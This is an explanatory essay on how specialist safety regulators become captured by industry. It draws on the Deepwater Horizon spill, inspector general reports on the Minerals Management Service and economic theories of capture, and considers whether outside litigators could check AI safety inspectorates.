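# Regulatory capture of specialist safety regulators: Deepwater Horizon, nuclear power and AI

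## What capture means and what happened in the Gulf in 2010

A specialist safety regulator, or inspectorate, is a public body with technical staff that writes safety rules for one industry, inspects the firms in it and can penalize them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for civilian nuclear plants, and until 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS) did it for offshore oil and gas. Regulatory capture occurs when the influence of the firms such a body oversees leads it to consistently serve them instead of the public. Scholars have debated capture since the mid-twentieth century, at first mostly over railroads, airlines and broadcasting. The debate now extends to artificial intelligence. Governments have created or proposed inspectorates to examine the developers of the most capable models, and many of the people qualified to staff these inspectorates work for those developers.

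Safety inspectors need detailed knowledge of the industry they regulate, as offshore drilling shows. A crew fills the well with a heavy fluid, called mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas in the rock below. Oil and gas push into the well if the mud is too light, and the mud cracks the rock and drains away if it is too heavy. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, describes how narrow the safe range was at one well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's engineers needed mud of about 14.0 pounds per gallon to hold the reservoir back. They calculated that drilling further would put as much pressure on the rock as mud of nearly 14.5 pounds per gallon, which might crack it, so they stopped some 1,800 feet short of the planned depth. An official who approves or rejects such plans has to understand that calculation,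 and most people who can do so learned how by drilling wells.

Few people have the expertise to regulate offshore drilling, and oil companies pay them well. The commission's co-chairs, Graham and Reilly, told Congress in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011) that in technically complex industries a government can hardly rely on its own personnel alone, especially where it cannot match private salaries. So inspectorates hire from the industry and lose staff back to it, a pattern known as the revolving door. They also depend on the firms for information. Graham and Reilly noted that the agency that briefly succeeded MMS relied heavily on rules that incorporated the industry's own technical standards.

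None of this is capture yet. The legal scholar Reiss (2014) objects to calling every close relationship between a regulator and its industry "capture", because doing so condemns the relationship in advance and hides what the public gains from it.

### The Macondo blowout

The Interior Department created MMS in 1982, and by 2010 the agency had roughly 1,600 employees. It leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them, and regulated the safety of their drilling. Interior broke up the agency a month after the accident.

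In March 2008 BP paid MMS a little over $34 million for the right to drill in a nine-square-mile block of the Gulf. Macondo was its first well there. BP's engineers in Houston designed the well, Transocean supplied the *Deepwater Horizon* rig and its crew, and Halliburton pumped the cement that should have sealed the bottom. On April 20, 2010 the crew was getting ready to close the well temporarily. To test the cement, they lowered the pressure inside the well and checked whether anything flowed in. Something did, but BP's supervisors and the Transocean crew decided the cause was harmless. They went on replacing heavy mud with seawater, which removed the weight holding back the oil and gas. Gas reached the rig and exploded at about 9:49 p.m. The blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of emergency valves on the seabed, failed to shut the well.

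Eleven workers died, and oil ran into the Gulf for 87 days. *Deepwater Horizon*, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the total as about four million barrels; the commission's estimate was nearer five million.

MMS had no rule that required the pressure test. Four days before the explosion, BP asked the agency for permission to set a cement plug 3,300 feet below the seabed, although regulations normally allowed a maximum of 1,000 feet. An MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The National Commission mainly blamed the management of the three companies, but also blamed the government for failing to oversee them.

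### Three conditions

Commentators described MMS as captured almost at once. In June 2010, one columnist wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that it had been a rubber stamp for BP. *Captured by Disaster?* (Carrigan, 2014) later observed that most people had asked why the agency was captured, but few had asked to what extent it was or how much that explained the spill.

Answering those questions takes a definition that a case can fail. The one most scholars now start from comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. On their account capture has occurred when regulation is repeatedly turned from the public interest toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A claim of capture therefore has to establish three things:

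1. The industry acted to influence the regulator, or the lawmakers above it.
2. Policy moved in the industry's favor, in the wording of the rules or in the way officials applied them.
3. The public lost by the move.

The loss to the public is the easiest of these to dispute, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss ask only that anyone who alleges capture state a view of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. In ProMarket, an online publication about economics and regulation, Carpenter suggests one workable test, which is to derive the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed and check whether policy has departed from them.

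A policy that favors an industry does little to prove capture by itself, because almost any regulation shifts money from some people to others, and a researcher looking for winners will find them. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which spared existing stations new competition, and the decision became a textbook case of capture. Moss and Carpenter, in the book's *Conclusion*, report that a closer look at the history found no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the decision.

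Influence is the hardest condition to document, and scholars have often accepted weak evidence for it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first big federal regulator. He wrote that such a commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older. Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter, and is not evidence of what the commission later did.

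Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard is strict enough to miss real cases. The difficulty is greatest with cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook through common background and social ties, without bribes or job offers. These regulators may sincerely believe they are serving the public, and no company need have planned it, but Carpenter and Moss would still want proof that firms set out to bring it about. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues require only an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence through some identifiable channel. This looser test seems more useful for inspectorates, where shared training and careers are the usual worry, but it makes false accusations easier.

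Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when firms have bent the rules in their favor but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace the agency. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare.

### What looks like capture

Lax oversight can also come from too little money, too little skill, or obedience to elected politicians who want more production, and MMS had all three problems.

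An agency with too few inspectors will let violations pass whatever its staff think of the industry. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarizes Carrigan's research, which found that the MMS budget favored revenue collection at the expense of regulation. Such underfunding is separate from capture only if the industry did not help cause it. The National Commission wrote that industry, members of Congress and several administrations had either resisted or failed to support efforts to fund and strengthen the regulator. When companies lobby to keep an inspectorate underfunded, they exert influence on the legislature instead of the agency.

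A regulator who lacks skill can easily be mistaken for one who defers to the company. The official who approved BP's deep plug did so after BP persuaded him in a conversation that it needed the depth. The commission's explanation was that MMS had not given him the training or guidance to judge whether the plan was as safe as the normal one. An honest official whose only source is the applicant will usually agree with the applicant. More training might have changed the MMS official's decision, whereas a captured official would have approved the plan even knowing how to judge it.

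The evidence for political obedience is the most detailed. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* counts the congressional hearings, excluding budget hearings, at which MMS staff testified. From 1982 to 1995, regulation was a substantial topic in 22 of 77. From 1996 to 2009, it came up in one of 41, and that one dealt mainly with drilling on land. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases in the Gulf, and in 2006 it told MMS to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year, most of them previously closed to drilling. President George W. Bush opened nearly all federal waters to exploration in 2008, and President Obama announced an expansion of offshore drilling shortly before the blowout. Voters had also shifted toward energy production. In a Gallup poll of March 2010, those who put it first outnumbered those who put the environment first by seven percentage points, whereas nine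 years earlier the environment had led by 16.

An agency that promotes drilling under those conditions is doing roughly what a democracy has asked of it. Carrigan's evidence makes it hard to argue that oil companies alone diverted MMS from its task. But it doesn't clear the companies, which also wanted more drilling and had their own ways of influencing Congress. Wanting more oil also didn't mean accepting untested cement, and the regulations still required any departure from the normal plug depth to be at least as safe.

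It matters whether a regulator's failure comes from capture or from a lack of skill, because the remedies differ and can work against each other. The quickest way to gain skill is to hire engineers from the oil companies, but they are likely to bring the industry's outlook with them.

### Weak rules and high barriers

Capture can push rules in two opposite directions. The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 essay shaped the modern theory, had in mind entry-barrier capture, in which established firms want strict regulation because it keeps out competitors. A large company can bear the expense of a license that costs millions, but a small one may be driven out of business. The best-supported American example is perhaps the airline industry under the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which carriers could enter the market until it was abolished, though Carpenter and Moss think that even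 there the proof of industry intent is incomplete.

In weak-rule capture, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive, firms save the cost of complying by getting rules loosened, left unenforced or never written. The charge against MMS is of this type. Moss and Carpenter judge that it is now probably much the more common of the two types, since most health, safety and environmental regulation imposes costs that firms would rather avoid. A captured regulator can also stop other regulators' rules from applying. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

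People debating AI often confuse the two meanings of capture. Wei and colleagues found that most commentators who warn of capture mean the entry-barrier kind, in which leading developers welcome licensing because start-ups could not afford it. But when they interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of them employed by a developer of general-purpose models, most worried instead that rules would be weak or absent. Most also thought that US policy had not been captured so far. These are the early opinions of a small sample, but the distinction affects what an additional enforcer could do. If an inspectorate is too lenient, lawsuits by others add missing pressure, but if strict rules are protecting large firms from competition, enforcing those rules more could make things worse.

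### The inspectorate and the litigator

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, usually elected, who can investigate companies and sue them under state law. State attorneys general, federal prosecutors and private plaintiffs all count as outside litigators because they work through the courts from outside the specialist regulator.

An inspectorate works mostly before anything goes wrong, by granting or refusing permits, visiting sites and ordering changes. A litigator has to persuade a court that a company broke the law, and the case usually begins after the damage is done. MMS ruled on BP's cement plug four days before the explosion. According to the EPA, the United States filed its complaint against BP on December 15, 2010, almost eight months after the explosion. Litigation can also prevent harm, since a judge can order a company to stop a dangerous practice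 before anyone is hurt, and a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent one. In *The BP Catastrophe*, the Center for Progressive Reform treats regulation and civil lawsuits as two defenses against industrial accidents and argues that weaknesses in both contributed to the spill.

The two kinds of enforcer also differ in how close they are to the industry. A lawyer in an attorney general's office may work on drug prices one year and data breaches the next, and is unlikely to be counting on a later career with an oil company. She can legally compel a company to hand over documents, so she depends less on its goodwill than an inspector who has to go back every month. But she knows far less about wells, and would probably have needed an expert witness to tell her what was wrong with a plug at 3,300 feet. If enforcers with more expertise tend to be less independent, can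 a second enforcer from outside supply the independence?

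## Theory: why expert regulators are captured and when a second enforcer helps

A company can gain influence over an expert regulator by outspending the public in politics, by rewarding officials who keep quiet, by overwhelming them with documents, or by winning them over to its way of thinking. Economists and legal scholars have a theory for each route, though most were thinking about prices, pollution or banking rather than safety inspection. An outside litigator would help more against some of these routes than others.

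### Concentrated gains and diffuse losses

Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something that industries demand and the political process supplies. Governments control money and legal powers that can make a group richer, so groups compete to have them used on their behalf. He concluded that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although scholars now treat the article and the phrase as almost synonymous.

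Stigler used the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action to explain how a few companies can beat millions of voters. The theory looks at what each member of a group has at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that dropping a safety rule saves five companies $100 million each and costs 100 million people $10 each in added risk. The public loses $1 billion, twice what the companies gain. But each company has good reason to hire lobbyists to save $100 million, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon writing to an official over $10. Engstrom (2013) describes capture of this kind as a structural problem, which can occur without dishonest officials.

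Later economists softened the theory. Sam Peltzman responded to some major consumer victories in the 1970s with a model in which officials weigh competing interests and sometimes decide against business. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) credits Stigler with opening regulation to political analysis but rejects the inference that regulation always does more harm than the problem it was meant to solve.

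Stigler's argument applies to any official whom organized groups can influence, expert or not, including an elected attorney general. A second enforcer still makes the industry's task harder, because it has to win over both enforcers.

### Paying a regulator to keep quiet

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, brought expertise into the theory. Their model has a monopoly firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress decides what to pay the firm but cannot see those costs, so it relies on the agency, which has the time and skill to investigate. Sometimes the agency finds proof of the firm's true costs, and sometimes it finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it has found and report that the search failed. Congress can't tell the difference because some honest searches fail.

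If Congress learns that the firm has low costs, it pays only what the firm needs. If Congress stays ignorant, the firm can pass itself off as high-cost and keep the difference. That difference is the firm's stake in the agency's silence. Against it stands the bonus that Congress pays the agency for producing proof, which the firm would have to make good. Doing so is expensive, since a benefit worth a dollar to an official costs the firm more than a dollar. Bribes risk prosecution, and officials would rather have cash than the dinners a company can safely buy them. If λ is that extra cost per dollar, collusion pays when:

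**stake > (1 + λ) × bonus**

Suppose silence is worth $10 million to the firm, the bonus is $3 million, and λ is 1, so each dollar of benefit costs the firm two dollars. The firm can then spend $6 million to keep $10 million. A $5 million bonus would raise the firm's cost to $10 million and remove the profit.

Bonuses cost taxpayers money, so Congress also reduces the hidden profit the firm has to protect by moving closer to simply reimbursing its costs. This gives the firm less reason to economize. Nobody in the model pays a bribe, because Congress designs the rules to make bribery pointless, but the public still loses because the firm is less efficient. We can therefore learn little about the harm done by the threat of capture from an absence of bribery.

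The model is about prices, but it applies fairly well to safety, where the firm's stake is the cost of the repairs or shutdown that a finding would trigger. As with prices, a captured agency's omissions will tend to favor the firm, because the firm pays only to suppress findings that would hurt it.

Laffont and Tirole show that a rival pressure group may not cancel the firm's influence. They add a group of local residents who suffer from the firm's pollution, and who benefit when Congress is poorly informed because it then orders less output. Both groups want the agency to hide information from Congress, though not the same information, and the firm's hidden profit rises as the residents become better organized. The published version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), states the general rule that a group has more power when it gains from the legislature's ignorance.

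In a footnote, Laffont and Tirole allow an exception for groups that act as watchdogs, which may leave the public better off by bringing in information and checking on the agency. In a companion paper on regulatory institutions, they consider hearings at which such groups can get a proposed rule changed. The value of these hearings depends partly on how well the watchdogs do their job. On this theory, an attorney general is useful for finding out what the inspectorate knows, and might achieve very little by pressing for tougher decisions without that knowledge.

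### Jobs in the industry

Laffont and Tirole list several rewards that can sway regulators, of which cash bribes are the rarest. Officials more often hope for a later job with the firm or its lawyers. They may also value friendships with people in the industry, or want companies not to criticize them in public. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who thought that officers might spoil their chances of a second career by controlling military contractors too firmly. Banning officials from taking jobs in the industry would make it even harder to hire experts.

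But the prospect of an industry job can also make an official stricter. An inspector can show a skill that companies will pay for by catching a subtle fault in a cement test, but not by approving everything. Strict enforcement also raises demand for people who understand the rules. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, a job earned through strict enforcement adds to the official's bonus for reporting, whereas a job given for leniency pays the official to stay silent.

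How the prospect of an industry job affects an official depends largely on who is hiring. A company that expects to face the same agency next year has reason to reward leniency, while a consultancy that sells compliance advice to the whole industry would rather hire an inspector whom companies feared. But an official who plans to sell knowledge of the rules also gains from making them complicated. It isn't clear from theory alone which effect is larger, so researchers have looked for evidence in officials' career records.

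### Too much information

The agency in Laffont and Tirole's model knows more than it reports, but a real agency may also receive more paper than its staff can read. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses "information capture" to mean that excessive information gives one side control over a rule. US law requires an agency writing an ordinary rule to consider everything submitted, and does almost nothing to keep submissions short. Companies can send letters, memoranda and formal comments, then file petitions and appeals once the rule is issued. Groups with less money eventually stop reading and drop out, so the agency hears mainly from the industry.

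Wagner argues that this can defeat officials who are determined to resist, and that it can happen even when no company set out to manipulate anyone. Neither better pay nor a ban on industry jobs would prevent it. One of her remedies is for judges to defer more to an agency's rule when a balanced range of groups has vigorously debated it.

She studied how the EPA writes pollution and toxics rules. Inspection differs in one important way, because an inspector can choose which valve to look at. But an inspector who relies on a company's own test reports has a similar problem, and so would three lawyers in an attorney general's office who received a copy of those reports.

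### A shared outlook

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that cultural capture could occur because regulators are more willing to accept a position from people they see as belonging to their own group, from people of higher status, and from people in their social circle.

He draws on experiments for each. Trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though platoons were assigned at random. Players whom researchers had labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random. In a supermarket, a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues behind her, who could watch her, but not if they rarely shared a shift.

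Kwak's own field is banking. In 2010, staff from a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, whom he took for one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

The anecdote is telling, but neither it nor the experiments with platoons and quizzes show that any decision changed. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because officials nearly always have other plausible reasons for what they believe. In a 2016 blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, he noted how hard it is to find data on things like whose children go to school together. He expects cultural capture to matter most when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it, which seems to be true of AI policy. Experts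 brought up companies' management of information in nine of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted, and cultural capture through status in seven.

A litigator's distance from the industry should help most here. Kwak cites the legal scholar Jonathan Macey, who wrote about the prominence of Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, in investigating financial scandals. Macey thought staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the specialist regulator, had grown used to existing market practices and saw no urgent need to change them. An outsider is less likely to have grown used to these practices, but may also fail to see why some of them are sensible.

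### Giving a third party the regulator's information

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, started from a study of 96 Australian regulators. It had found that agencies were more cooperative, and less inclined to prosecute, when the same inspectors dealt regularly with the same companies and when many of the inspectors came from the industry. That might be capture or a sensible working relationship, because the same conditions produce both. Ayres and Braithwaite make this point about the revolving door between regulators and industry.

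They show what cooperation is worth with figures for an imaginary polluter, borrowed from the political scientist John Scholz:

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm cooperates** | 100 tons removed, costing the firm $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm and the agency both do better by cooperating than by fighting, because a flexible agency lets the firm use cheaper methods that the rulebook didn't foresee. But each is tempted to cheat. The firm can save $1 million by slacking while the agency is lenient, and the agency can gain 25 tons by accepting the firm's extra effort and then still insisting on the letter of the rules. If they deal with each other year after year, either can punish cheating the next time, and cooperation may last. But this also gives the firm time to learn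 which officials it can corrupt. Rotating inspectors or narrowing their discretion makes both capture and cooperation harder.

In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, a captured agency gives some weight to the firm's costs as well as to the public's benefit. A little weight on the firm's costs can be useful, since it stops the agency from insisting on pointless compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", though Carpenter and Moss would presumably not call it capture, because the public gains. With enough weight on those costs, however, the agency would rather let the firm evade the rules and remove 50 tons than fight it and get 75 removed. The agency then stops punishing cheating, so the firm loses its reason to cooperate.

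Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is tripartism, which brings in a third party such as an environmental group or a trade union. The third party receives all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In a unionized factory, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, get a copy of the report, and be able to take the company to court if the inspector did not. Most Australian states had recently moved in this direction when Ayres and Braithwaite wrote.

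A firm that wants to cheat now has to win over the agency and every group with the right to sue, because any one of them can bring a case. If there are three such groups, each as expensive to influence as the agency, the firm has to spend four times as much for the same gain.

Companies can capture these groups as well. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the position open to challenge. If every member can see the records, rivals can expose leaders who have sold out and take their place. *Self-interest and Responsive Regulation*, a critique of the book, replies that this underestimates how subtle and varied the influence of interest groups is, and predicts that giving such groups regulatory powers would bring the public little benefit.

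Ayres and Braithwaite worried more about zeal. A group whose supporters enjoy a fight may go after firms that are cooperating and so destroy the cooperation. A little evidence supports this. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement across 34 American states and found it less effective at preventing injuries where labor was more involved. However, he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and poor enforcement could easily cause complaints.

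They also think that shutting a group out makes it more zealous. A group that can't see what a firm is doing will sometimes attack firms that comply and spare firms that cheat, and both mistakes make cheating more attractive. In their model, a group that knows nothing does best by always attacking. This matters for state attorneys general, who can sue but do not ordinarily sit in on an inspectorate's negotiations or read its files. They can demand a company's documents, but that helps only if they know what to ask for.

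### When lawsuits work better than inspection

Tripartism assumes that a lawsuit is worth bringing. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares making companies pay for the harm they cause with regulating them in advance, and identifies four considerations for choosing between them.

1. **Who knows the risk.** If a company understands its own dangers better than officials do, the threat of having to pay lets it choose the best precautions. If officials know more, they should set the rules.
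2. **Whether the company can pay.** A company worth $1 billion that might cause $10 billion of damage has at most $1 billion to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit makes it less careful than it should be.
3. **Whether it may escape suit.** Victims may not know who harmed them, or may each have lost too little to go to court.
4. **Administrative cost.** Courts do most of their work after something has gone wrong, while an inspectorate costs money every year, accidents or not.

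In a working paper the year before, Shavell concluded that activities posing serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation in important respects. An advanced AI developer probably knows its models better than any official, which favors lawsuits. But the developer might be unable to pay for a very large accident, and victims might struggle to trace their losses to a particular model, which favors regulation.

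Capture is not one of the four factors. If an inspectorate knows about a danger and does nothing, its superior knowledge is worth less, and the case for lawsuits is stronger. But the company is still no better able to pay for a catastrophe, so it makes more sense to add a litigator than to replace the inspectorate with one.

### An invented example

How much the addition achieves depends heavily on what the litigator can see. The numbers that follow are invented.

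Suppose companies commit 100 serious breaches of safety rules in a year. An inspectorate with good engineers spots 80 of them, but it is partly captured and acts on only 40% of those, or 32. A litigator with no engineers spots 20 of the 100 and acts on 90% of those, or 18. If the two work independently, the inspectorate has already dealt with about six of those 18. The other 12 raise the number of breaches acted on from 32 to about 44.

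If the litigator can read the inspectorate's files, it learns of the 48 breaches that the inspectors found but did not act on. It acts on 90% of these, or about 43, and also catches about four of the 20 that the inspectors missed. The total rises to about 79.

| Arrangement | Breaches acted on, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Partly captured inspectorate alone | 32 |
| With a litigator working independently | 44 |
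| With a litigator twice as good at spotting breaches, but no files | 56 |
| Inspectorate cured of capture (acts on 90%), no litigator | 72 |
| Partly captured inspectorate, with a litigator who reads its files | 79 |
| The same, once the inspectorate stops writing findings down | 44 |

Doubling the litigator's own skill adds 12 breaches to the total, while access to the inspectors' files adds 35. The files let the litigator use the inspectors' expertise to act on breaches the inspectors are unwilling to pursue.

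That gain disappears entirely if the inspectorate stops writing its findings down. Officials who would rather not act have a reason to settle things by telephone if they know an attorney general will read the file. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency can always claim that it found nothing. A right to read the records therefore does little unless the inspectorate also has a duty to keep them. Handing over the companies' raw data instead would make concealment harder, but it would give the litigator too much to read, which is the problem Wagner describes. A short, dated entry for each inspection and approval, with the reasons, might avoid both difficulties.

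The example makes several generous assumptions. It treats all breaches as equally serious and all enforcement as equally prompt, and leaves out mistaken accusations. It assumes that the litigator is not captured and that the inspectorate doesn't take the company's side in court, as a federal banking regulator did in a case over credit card late fees that Kwak describes. It also assumes that the litigator notices breaches independently of whether inspectors act on them. If the litigator noticed only the obvious breaches that inspectors already act on, the total without files would stay at 32, and if it noticed only those they neglect, the total would be 50.

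The example also assumes that inspectors keep spotting 80 breaches. Companies volunteer some of what inspectors know, and they may volunteer less once a prosecutor can read the file. A litigator with access to the files would still do better than one without, unless inspectors spotted fewer than about 35 breaches. But if inspectors spotted only 40 and also stopped keeping records, the total would be about 31, slightly worse than with no litigator.

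## Official inquiries: what they found inside the Minerals Management Service

Nobody has counted the breaches that MMS inspectors noticed and let pass, so the closest substitute is the work of investigators who read the agency's e-mail, questioned its staff and reviewed its rules. The Interior Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with its own criminal investigators, examined the agency's royalty office in Colorado and one of its inspection offices in Louisiana. Investigators wrote up both cases before the *Deepwater Horizon* exploded, so knowledge of the blowout could not have influenced their findings. The National Commission reported in January 2011, after the blowout, so hindsight could have influenced its findings.

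### Gifts at the royalty office

A company that produces oil or gas from a federal lease owes the government a share, called a royalty. Under the royalty-in-kind program, MMS took this share as oil or gas instead of money and sold it. The program's staff, 50 to 60 people in Lakewood, Colorado, sold more than $4 billion worth in the 2006 fiscal year. They compared bids from oil companies, picked the winners and negotiated changes to the contracts.

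In 2006 a confidential source told the inspector general that these employees had grown too close to the companies. Investigators conducted more than 100 interviews, read thousands of e-mails, and obtained employees' bank records and the expense records of four oil and gas companies. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report of MMS Oil Marketing Group* (2008) concluded that between 2002 and mid-2006, 19 employees, about a third of the staff, had accepted gifts from companies they did business with.

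Federal rules allowed an employee to accept an unsolicited gift worth up to $20, and no more than $50 a year from any one source. Eight of the 19 exceeded those limits. The documented gifts to the nine employees investigators examined most closely came to less than $7,000, but two marketers between them accepted gifts on at least 135 occasions, or more than twice a month. Investigators also found that two marketers had had brief sexual relationships with company representatives and neither had stepped aside from work involving those companies.

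Many staff said they had to socialize with the industry to learn about the market, but one company representative said people rarely discussed business at these events. "It was about the skiing," he said. Representatives of one major oil company told investigators that they also dealt with officials at the Department of Energy, who routinely turned down meals and gifts. The same industry was making the same offers to both groups, so the difference probably lay in the Lakewood office and its managers. Nearly all the employees under investigation had attended ethics briefings every year.

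The program's director had approved of staff going to industry events. The Interior Department's Office of Inspector General (2008) investigated him separately after a confidential source alleged that he had outside work that conflicted with his job. The investigation found that he had received $30,000 for promoting a consulting firm's services to oil and gas companies, and almost $1,000 in gifts from the industry, according to *New Investigative Reports Show Government's Ethical and Management Failures*, a digest by House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's staff.

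It is harder to say what the companies got in return. Most of their representatives admitted buying the meals and drinks but denied wanting any favor for them. The office had no written procedure for amending a bid, or for awarding a contract to anyone but the highest bidder. According to The Black Vault, a website that republishes government records, staff changed 121 of 718 bid packages, all but three in the companies' favor, at a cost of $4.4 million. Even in an honest office, most changes would probably have favored the companies, because a company has little reason to ask for a change that would cost it money. Nobody traced any of the changes to a particular gift. Investigators also spent seven months trying to interview five Chevron employees, who eventually declined.

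In *Testimony of Earl E. Devaney*, Devaney (2008), the inspector general, emphasized to Congress that most of the program's employees had taken no part in the misconduct and that it did not implicate MMS as a whole. He thought the most serious problem was a culture in which some employees considered themselves exempt from the rules. In the summer of 2006, a group of them had started drafting their own ethics guidance, arguing that the government's rules were meant for officials who judge an industry rather than trade with it.

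The Lakewood staff had a point about their job, though not about the gifts. They sold oil and did not inspect rigs. Their conduct shows how readily officials who work among oil traders adopt the traders' habits, but it is weak evidence of whether MMS enforced its safety rules.

### Inspectors in Lake Charles

The inspection office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, is much more relevant to the capture of safety regulators. Its inspectors visited offshore platforms, checked them against the regulations and wrote up violations, which could lead to fines. A clean record did more for a company than avoid fines, because MMS gave safety awards to the companies with the fewest violations and penalties in each district, and the winners used the awards in their marketing.

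In October 2008 an anonymous letter to the US attorney in New Orleans alleged that MMS employees were accepting gifts from companies they oversaw. The alleged gifts included hunting and fishing trips from the Island Operating Company, a contractor that helped platform owners comply with federal regulations. The inspector general's staff reviewed hundreds of e-mails and financial disclosure forms, spoke to confidential sources, and interviewed 15 inspectors and supervisors.

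The gifts are well established because several inspectors admitted to them. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) describes an inspector who attended 12 golf, shooting, hunting and fishing events at companies' expense and won a shotgun as a door prize. Two others flew on a private plane to a college football game in Atlanta as guests of a manager at an offshore production company. One of them first said he had repaid his host for the tickets, then admitted in a second interview that he had not. Only one employee in the Gulf region reported any gifts on the disclosure forms for 2005 to 2009.

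There is no proof that the gifts made inspectors more lenient. One inspector said the companies got a "better working relationship" but insisted he had never ignored a violation because of a gift or a friendship. The most incriminating document is an April 2006 e-mail exchange in which a ConocoPhillips employee asked another inspector whether he ever took bribes. The inspector answered that he accepted "gifts" from certain people, whom he described as "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway." When investigators showed him the message, he suggested he might have meant a shooting event, and denied ever neglecting his duties in exchange for a gift.

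If he meant what he wrote, he would have let his friends off even without the gifts, which is close to what Kwak means by cultural capture. The district manager, Larry Williamson, told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." Almost all of his inspectors had worked for oil companies on the platforms they now inspected, and some had hunted and fished with the companies' employees since childhood. Mary Kendall, the acting inspector general, wrote in her covering memo that what worried her most was how easily inspectors moved between industry and government. She also accepted that MMS relied on hiring people with industry experience.

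A second allegation, that inspectors let companies fill out the government's inspection forms, got more attention than the evidence deserved. A confidential source said that company employees completed the forms in pencil and that inspectors then wrote over the pencil in ink. Investigators reviewed 556 files and found a few with both pencil and ink, but could not tell whether anyone had altered them fraudulently. A lead inspector said that inspectors often used pencil themselves. Spak (2010) nonetheless reported the allegation as a finding in *Feds Let Big Oil Fill Out Own Inspection Forms*. The lead inspector also said that inspectors routinely signed one another's names, so the files could not reliably show even who had done an inspection and would have been of little use to an outside litigator.

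In the third matter, an inspector who had once worked for Island Operating Company began discussing a return to it in June 2008. He asked in an e-mail whether the company would pay him $65,000 a year, and he left MMS in August to join it. The department's rules required an official to get a written waiver before handling anything that affected a prospective employer's finances. Any discussion of a job beyond asking for an application form counted as seeking employment.

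Before the talks began, he had inspected the company's platforms 47 times and recorded 16 violations. During the talks, he inspected them four more times and recorded none. He had a conflict of interest, and it is reasonable to suspect that he went easy on his next employer, but four inspections are too few to establish that he did. If the 16 violations came from 16 different inspections, the chance of four clean ones in a row was about 19% even if he had changed nothing. The chance was higher if he had sometimes found several violations in one inspection. Federal prosecutors declined to bring a case.

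Kendall's memo wrongly states that all the conduct in the report took place before 2007. The job talks were in 2008, and one inspector admitted using methamphetamine in February 2009 and said he might have been under its influence at work the next day. The gifts do seem to have become much rarer by then. Inspectors repeatedly said this was because MMS had fired Don Howard.

Howard was a regional supervisor in New Orleans, well above the Lake Charles inspectors. Between 2004 and 2006 he accepted about $6,678 in fishing, hunting, flights and meals from Rowan, a drilling contractor. After one of Rowan's rigs sank in Hurricane Rita, Howard improperly sent the company a letter ordering it to salvage the wreck, apparently at the company's own request. The letter seemed at the time to be integral to Rowan's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance. MMS fired Howard in January 2007. He later pleaded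 guilty to leaving a gift off his disclosure form, and a judge sentenced him to a year's probation and a $3,000 fine.

Howard's case is the only one in which investigators identified an official act that followed the gifts and benefited the company that gave them. But the likely losers were insurers, and the letter did not relax any safety rule. His case is also the best evidence in either report that enforcement worked, because his dismissal seems to have changed what people across the region considered acceptable after years of ethics training had failed to do so.

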